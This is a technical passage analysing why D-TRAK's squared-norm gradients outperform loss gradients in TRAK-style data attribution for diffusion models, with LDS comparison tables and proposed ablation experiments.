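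Sign errors are easy to make because conventions differ. For the margin, a helpful example has a positive score if scores describe the effect of adding an example, and a negative score if they describe the effect of removing it. One check is to score a training example against itself. Training on an image normally lowers the loss on that image, so this score should be negative when the LDS target is the loss. TRAK with all weights set to one always makes this score positive, so its scores need to be flipped.

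A negative LDS doesn't always mean that the sign is wrong. On CelebA, Zheng and colleagues found that pixel similarity had an LDS of −4.94 on generated images and 5.58 on test images, so flipping the sign would make the LDS on test images negative.

Even a fair comparison may hold only for the attribution method it used. Li and colleagues looked for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images by their effect on correctly labelled ones. Replacing the loss on the query side with the raw score of the correct class raised average precision from 0.349 to 0.602 with TracIn, but lowered it from 0.535 to 0.421 with LiSSA, an influence function method that approximates the inverse Hessian.

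## Why a mismatched output can work

According to TRAK's derivation, the gradients of a diffusion model's training loss should be the best features for predicting that loss. The gradients of the squared norm of the predicted noise work better, and Zheng and colleagues wrote that they could not give a satisfactory theoretical explanation for this.

An explanation has to fit three facts. The features work well when the gradient weights the network's outputs by the predicted noise, by the added noise or equally, but not when it weights them by the residual. The norms that make good features are useless as targets. Loss gradients work well in the influence function of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, which inverts a different matrix.

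None of the five explanations below fits all of these results. Sampling noise and curvature account for part of the loss's poor performance, and similarity between images best fits the success of the odd replacements.

### Cancellation

The gradient of the simple loss is the difference between 2ε_θᵀJ and 2εᵀJ, where J = ∇ε_θ is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the model's predicted values. In a well-trained model these two terms are nearly equal, so their difference is small. Each term is a good feature by itself, which is why both ends of Zheng and colleagues' interpolation perform better than the middle.

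If cancellation is the problem, it should get worse as the model fits its training data better. This is consistent with the results for different checkpoints, where the simple loss did best before the end of training and the squared norm did best at the end. Zheng and colleagues also point to a similar problem in adversarial attacks, where an attacker looks for a small change to an image that fools a classifier. The loss gradient can be a poor guide in this search, and attackers often do better with the gradient of another function.

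Short gradients are harmless in themselves, because TRAK's ranking stays the same if the user scales the damping to match. Cancellation can do harm only if it removes more of the useful signal than of the noise, or if it shortens some gradients much more than others. The first possibility involves sampling noise, and the second involves curvature.

### Sampling noise

*Concept-TRAK* points out that the loss gradient is random in two ways, because the added noise is both the network's target and part of its input. The resulting gradients are noisy and need a lot of averaging. Using the squared norm of the network's output instead of the loss removes the randomness from the target but not from the input.

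If this were the whole problem, the simple loss should catch up as the number of timesteps grows. It still trails by ten points on CIFAR-2 test images when TRAK uses all 1,000. To see how much noise remains at that point, we can borrow the formula that Vary and colleagues use for averaging over models. With T timesteps, the LDS should be its noise-free value divided by √(1 + c/T), where c measures how noisy the features are. Fitting this to the scores for 100 and 1,000 timesteps gives the following values (LDS in percent):

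| Feature output and images | c | 10 timesteps, forecast | 10 timesteps, measured | Unlimited timesteps, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss, test | 37 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 22.8 |
| Squared norm, test | 12 | 22.1 | 24.8 | 32.6 |
| Simple loss, generated | 77 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 16.0 |
| Squared norm, generated | 14 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 24.1 |

The formula is only approximate here because evenly spaced timesteps are not independent draws, but it predicts the scores for ten timesteps fairly well. The loss features are three to six times as noisy as the squared-norm features, so *Concept-TRAK* is right that they need more averaging. But on test images, removing all the noise would shrink the gap only from about 14 points to about 10.

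The interpolation also counts against this explanation. At η = 0, the weights in the gradient are nothing but the randomly drawn noise, yet these features still beat those of the simple loss. (They don't average to zero, because the same noise is part of the network's input.)

Noise matters more on ArtBench-2, where the simple loss caught up with eight models, or with 1,000 timesteps and the best checkpoint.

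### Removing the data distribution

Lin and colleagues, who proposed the Diffusion Attribution Score, regard the loss as a comparison between the model and the data. They think the squared norm works better because it leaves out the added noise, which removes the influence of the data distribution and makes the scores depend only on the model.

Bringing the added noise back should then make the features worse. But at η = 0 the weights consist entirely of added noise, and the features are still better than the loss's. Also, no set of features predicts the squared norm, which should be predictable if it isolated the effect of training data on the model.

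The argument also leaves out the role of the training image's gradient. Training moves the parameters along the gradient of the loss, so this gradient connects an image to the resulting model. The squared norm omits the comparison with the data, which may be reasonable when measuring the query, but using its gradient for the training images breaks the connection that the theory depends on.

### Curvature

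TRAK's Gram matrix stands in for the loss's second derivatives, which determine how far the parameters move after a deletion. For one noisy image, the second derivatives of the squared error are

2JᵀJ + 2 Σₖ rₖ ∇²ε_θ,ₖ,

where rₖ is the k-th number in the residual and ε_θ,ₖ is the k-th predicted number. If the network is linear in its parameters, as TRAK assumes after linearizing, the second term is zero. The theory therefore calls for JᵀJ, added up over images, timesteps and noise draws.

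TRAK builds its matrix from products of feature gradients instead. Ignoring the averaging over timesteps for now, one noisy image contributes

- with the simple loss: 4Jᵀ(r rᵀ)J
- with the squared norm: 4Jᵀ(ε_θ ε_θᵀ)J

If the entries of the predicted noise behaved like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, regardless of J, then ε_θ ε_θᵀ would average to the identity matrix. For example, if there are two entries, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the diagonal products are always 1, and the off-diagonal products are equally likely to be 1 or −1, so they average to 0. Under this assumption, the squared norm would give 4JᵀJ on average, which is the right matrix up to a constant. This heuristic argument offers a reason why the wrong output could produce a better matrix than the right one.

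Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the same identity deliberately. Calculating the full J takes too much compute, so they draw fresh random noise η and compute Jᵀη in a single backward pass. The outer products of these vectors average to JᵀJ because η is independent noise. The noise added during training doesn't appear in JᵀJ, so replacing the simple loss with the squared norm would leave their matrix unchanged.

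The simple loss would also give the right matrix, up to a constant, if its residuals were equally large everywhere, but they are much larger at the least noisy timesteps, which therefore dominate its matrix. At t = 1,000 the input is almost pure noise and the network can nearly copy it, while at t = 1 the network has to predict noise a hundredth as strong as the image. The weights (1 − p)² cause a similar problem for classifiers.

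A small example shows how this can change a ranking. Suppose the network predicts one number. There are 100 noisy training images with residuals of size 0.1, whose gradients J lie along one direction, and 100 with residuals of size 0.5, whose gradients lie along another direction at right angles to the first. All the gradients have length 1, every prediction has size 1, and the query has a component of 1 along both directions. Leaving out constant factors, the sizes of the scores are:

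| Matrix | Gradients of query and training images | Residual 0.1 | Residual 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JᵀJ (theory) | Simple loss | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Simple loss (TRAK) | Simple loss | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Squared norm (D-TRAK) | Squared norm | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared norm | Simple loss | 0.001 | 0.005 |

TRAK ranks the two groups in the wrong order. D-TRAK uses the right matrix but gives both groups the same score, because its training gradients no longer contain the residual. The combination in the last row would do better than either method.

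### Where the curvature argument breaks

The predicted noise depends on the image, most heavily at the least noisy timesteps, where the network can't recover much of the added noise. At very noisy timesteps, the network recovers nearly all of the added noise, so the prediction is close to independent noise.

TRAK also averages each image's gradients over timesteps before multiplying them. If the predictions at different timesteps were independent and had mean zero, the products of gradients from different timesteps would cancel on average, and the matrix would still be proportional to JᵀJ. But the features would also average towards zero. If a query and a training image used different noise, the product of their features would have mean zero, so D-TRAK would rank the training images at random.

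D-TRAK does better with more timesteps, so its features must contain something that averaging doesn't remove. That can only come from the way the predicted noise depends on the image, but the heuristic assumes there is no such dependence.

This also gives a way to test the argument. Going from 100 to 1,000 timesteps should shrink the part of D-TRAK's matrix that comes from independent noise to a tenth of its size and leave the part that depends on the image unchanged. If the noise part caused the squared norm's lead, most of that lead should disappear. On CIFAR-2 test images, it fell only from 11.3 points to 10.0.

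The average of the predicted numbers is an even clearer counterexample. It gives every row of J the same weight for every image, so all entries of the matrix between Jᵀ and J are equal, and the matrix never averages to the identity. Yet the features computed from this average score nearly as well as those from the squared norm.

The results of Mlodozeniec and colleagues support one half of the curvature argument, that loss gradients do badly in TRAK at least partly because of the matrix. With EK-FAC in its place, loss gradients predicted the loss better than D-TRAK did on CIFAR-2, CIFAR-10 and ArtBench. EK-FAC builds each layer's matrix from two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs, the full matrix would have 62.5 billion entries, while the two smaller ones have 250,000 each.

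Better predictions took more compute. On one A100 processor, computing the matrix for CIFAR-2 took three and a half hours, and the training gradients took another 35 minutes. TRAK's training gradients took about an hour and a half. For CIFAR-10, the matrix alone took 35 hours.

EK-FAC was also much less sensitive to damping than TRAK and D-TRAK. It worked with almost any sufficiently small value, and the default was 10⁻⁸. If the squared norm gave D-TRAK something close to JᵀJ, D-TRAK should have worked with small damping values too.

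Both versions of TRAK need damping on CIFAR-2 because the projected gradients have more dimensions than there are training images. The dataset has 5,000 images, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues projected the gradients to 32,768 dimensions. With almost no damping, every training image then gets a score of 1 against itself and 0 against every other training image, even a near-duplicate. Damping restores the connections between similar images. This problem affects both output functions, so it can't explain why one beats the other.

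Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested the effect of the matrix alone. On CIFAR-2, they kept loss gradients for the query and the training images, and compared JᵀJ with the matrix of loss gradients that TRAK uses. They approximated each matrix with EK-FAC and with K-FAC, a simpler relative. JᵀJ gave only slightly better predictions, which suggests that weighting by the residuals is not the main fault in TRAK's matrix.

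The order of averaging may matter more. In most of the versions tested, the approximation multiplies gradients together separately for each noise draw and image position, then averages the products. One version of the loss-gradient matrix instead averages the gradients over timesteps, noise and positions before multiplying, much as TRAK averages over timesteps and noise. This version performed worst of all, but because it also averages over positions, the result doesn't show which kind of averaging hurt performance.

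### Similarity between images

Perhaps D-TRAK works because its features record which images resemble each other, and training images that resemble the query usually affect its loss the most. With all weighting terms set to 1, D-TRAK's scores for a query z are exactly the numbers w₁, ..., wₙ that minimize

‖φ(z) − Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ)‖² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ².

D-TRAK approximates the query's feature as a weighted sum of the training images' features, and λ keeps the weights small. An image with many near-duplicates gets a low score because the weight is divided among them. This is a sensible measure of similarity for any features, whether or not their gradients are related to the loss.

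Similarity would explain why the average of the predicted noise works and why the norms fail as targets. A feature can identify similar images even when the underlying output is not predictable. It is still unclear whether similarity alone can predict the results of retraining.

A mismatched output can work to a surprising extent, according to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*. The paper's method does not use the trained model. It relies on an exact formula for the ideal denoiser on a finite training set, which estimates the clean image as a weighted average of the training images, with more weight on those closest to the noisy input. Such a denoiser would only copy its training data, so a theory by Kamb and Ganguli restricts it to small patches and lets it match a patch from anywhere in a training image.

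The attribution method uses these weights as scores. It adds noise to the query and compares each of its patches, u, with every training patch, v. The weight is

exp(−‖u − √ᾱₜ v‖² / (2(1 − ᾱₜ))),

divided by the sum of the weights over all training patches. For each patch of the query, a training image gets the total weight of its 100 best-matching patches. The method adds these totals up over the query and averages them over five timesteps, t = 100 to 500, using larger patches at the noisier ones. It also compares the patches at half resolution.

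The paper compares this method with the ten-timestep versions of TRAK and D-TRAK. The table instead uses Zheng and colleagues' 100-timestep scores, which makes the comparison harder. Scores are LDS in percent.

| Dataset and images | CLIP similarity | Patch similarity | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, test | 8.54 | 24.88 | 23.59 | 33.74 |
| CIFAR-2, generated | 4.01 | 15.91 | 15.87 | 25.67 |
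| CIFAR-10, test | 3.39 | 11.81 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 1.69 | 7.41 | 10.33 | 16.11 |
| CelebA, test | 10.92 | 16.89 | 20.02 | 28.69 |
| CelebA, generated | 3.03 | 13.92 | 14.71 | 21.47 |

On CIFAR-2, comparing patches predicts the results of retraining about as well as TRAK's loss gradients do. The patch sizes were chosen by their LDS on test images, which may inflate the test-image scores a little, but they weren't retuned for the generated images. D-TRAK still scores much higher, so it must capture either a better kind of similarity or something else about the model.

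The paper's removal tests include a control that Zheng and colleagues left out, which is to delete the training images with the highest CLIP similarity to the query. On CIFAR-2, the median distance between old and new pictures was 6.68 for deletions by CLIP similarity, 7.68 for D-TRAK and 8.43 for patch similarity. On CelebA, the distances were 10.30, 13.18 and 14.38. When the change was measured by CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures instead, D-TRAK's deletions had a slightly larger effect than those by patch similarity. So D-TRAK finds images that matter more than general lookalikes, but patch similarity finds them about as well.

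There is also a theoretical reason to expect influence to follow similarity. Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, worked out how the ideal score function, which guides the generator towards more probable images, changes when one image gains a little weight in the training data. At a noisy image xₜ, the rate of change is

(qᵢ(xₜ) / p(xₜ)) · (sᵢ(xₜ) − s(xₜ)),

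where qᵢ is the probability density of noisy versions of training image i, p is the density of noisy versions of the whole training set, and sᵢ and s are the corresponding score functions. The image pulls the generator towards itself, and the pull is strong only where noisy versions of that image are relatively common. The formula contains no parameter gradients, no Gram matrix and no output function.

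For an ideal denoiser that compares whole images, this pull is extremely selective. At t = 500, a training image whose scaled-down version lies at a distance of 54 from the noisy query has a density e⁵⁸ times lower than one at a distance of 53. Real networks generalize instead of copying the nearest image, which helps explain why patches work so much better than whole-image pixel comparisons. Scarvelis and Solomon account for this generalization by using the trained network's own score function and density for s and p. They then follow the change through the generation steps to predict how the final image will change.

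The predictions were tested by retraining models with 10% of the training weight on new images. The new images were digits in computer fonts for a model of handwritten digits, and photographs resembling "a photo of an old man" for a model of celebrity portraits. The median correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.31 for the digits and 0.46 for the portraits. A baseline that matched each picture to the new training distribution had correlations of 0.15 and 0.04. When the original models were fine-tuned on the new images instead, the correlations rose to 0.51 and 0.66.

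These correlations are moderate, and they concern the effect of a group of images rather than a ranking of individual images. Still, they show that one can predict part of the effect of training data without choosing an output function.

A result from *Concept-TRAK* fits the similarity explanation less well. The paper tested whether the top ten training images for a generated portrait shared its attributes (glasses, a smile, and whether the person was male). For combinations of attributes that the training set contained, TRAK's images matched 84% of the time and D-TRAK's only 50%, roughly what random choice would give for yes-or-no attributes. On simple coloured shapes, D-TRAK scored 100% and TRAK 80%. If D-TRAK measures similarity, that similarity must depend more on things like texture and layout than on these attributes.

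The most direct test would be to correlate D-TRAK's scores with patch similarity for the same queries. If the scores no longer predicted the results of retraining after controlling for patch similarity, the explanation would be nearly complete.

### What survives of TRAK's derivation

The derivation combines a linearized model, a Newton step and an output that matches the target. The linearized model describes poorly what retraining does to a diffusion model. The loss gradients sum to zero at the end of training, so under the linearized model, if deleting one half of the training set raises the query's loss, deleting the other half must lower it by the same amount. In reality, both deletions usually raise the loss, because each leaves the model with only half the data.

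Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed this mismatch when they retrained models on random halves of the training data. Their influence function predicted increases and decreases in loss about equally often, but the loss on generated images nearly always rose. On CIFAR-2, the losses they checked at t = 1, 50 and 100 rose every time. The predicted changes were also too large. These errors in sign and size don't lower the LDS, because it depends only on ranks.

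The next test made a smaller change to the training data, which should make a linear approximation more accurate. It kept every training image but halved the weight of a random subset. For timesteps up to t = 200, the influence function now failed completely to predict the loss at a timestep from the gradient at the same timestep. Gradients from noisier timesteps had stronger correlations with these losses, but with the wrong sign. The retrained models showed a similar reversal, as those with a lower loss at one timestep tended to have a higher loss at others. So the method's success on random halves can't simply be due to an accurate linear approximation.

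The matrix from the Newton step has better support. TRAK performs very poorly on classifiers without it, and plain dot products of loss gradients do badly on diffusion models. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' comparisons, matrix approximations that should be closer to the true second derivatives gave better attributions, although the comparisons didn't measure how close each one was. But an inverse matrix also helps measure similarity by discounting features that many images share, so its success doesn't prove that TRAK works by estimating how the parameters move.

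The matching output has the weakest support. In TRAK, it performs worse than outputs with no theoretical connection to the target. Even with EK-FAC, the simple loss predicts the ELBO better than the ELBO itself does. The theory still gives a good reason to use loss gradients for the training images, and these gradients work well when the matrix is good enough.

### Changing one part at a time

D-TRAK replaces the loss in the query's gradient, the training images' gradients and the Gram matrix. An experiment would have to make these replacements separately to show which of them helps.

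Mlodozeniec and colleagues changed only the matrix in one test and only the query's output in another, but neither test used the squared norm. *Concept-TRAK* comes closer to measuring the effect of each change, since it adds its changes to TRAK one after another. It tests them on 48 generated images from models that had learned a new concept from a few example pictures. The score is the share of those examples that the method ranks in its top ten, out of more than 100,000 images.

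| Change, added to those above | Share of examples found |
|---|---|
| TRAK with the simple loss | 0.04 |
| Concept loss for the query | 0.261 |
| New loss for the training images | 0.335 |
| Fixed noisy images instead of random noise | 0.564 |
| Normalized gradients | 0.955 |

Changing only the query's output had a large effect, but it also changed the question from what influenced the whole picture to what influenced one concept. Removing the random noise also helped, which is consistent with the paper's view of loss gradients. Each change was added on top of the previous ones, so the size of each gain may depend on the order. The test also measures retrieval, not the effect of retraining.

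A more decisive experiment would use either the simple loss or the squared norm in each of the three places, which gives eight combinations, including TRAK and D-TRAK. All eight could share the same noise draws and retrained models, so the only extra computation would be for the gradients and for tuning the damping separately. The right sign for mixed combinations isn't obvious, so it would have to be chosen using training subsets that the final score doesn't use.

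If the squared norm helps because of curvature, using it only in the Gram matrix should give most of the gain. If it helps because loss gradients are too noisy or lose too much information through cancellation, replacing them for the query or the training images should help even if the Gram matrix still uses them. If it helps because of similarity, combinations that use different kinds of features for the query and the training images should do badly.

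Two additions would distinguish between the remaining possibilities. The first is to build a matrix from fresh random noise, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do, but with TRAK's random projection instead of EK-FAC. The second is to build every matrix twice, once by averaging the gradients over timesteps before multiplying them together, and once by multiplying them at each timestep and then averaging the products.
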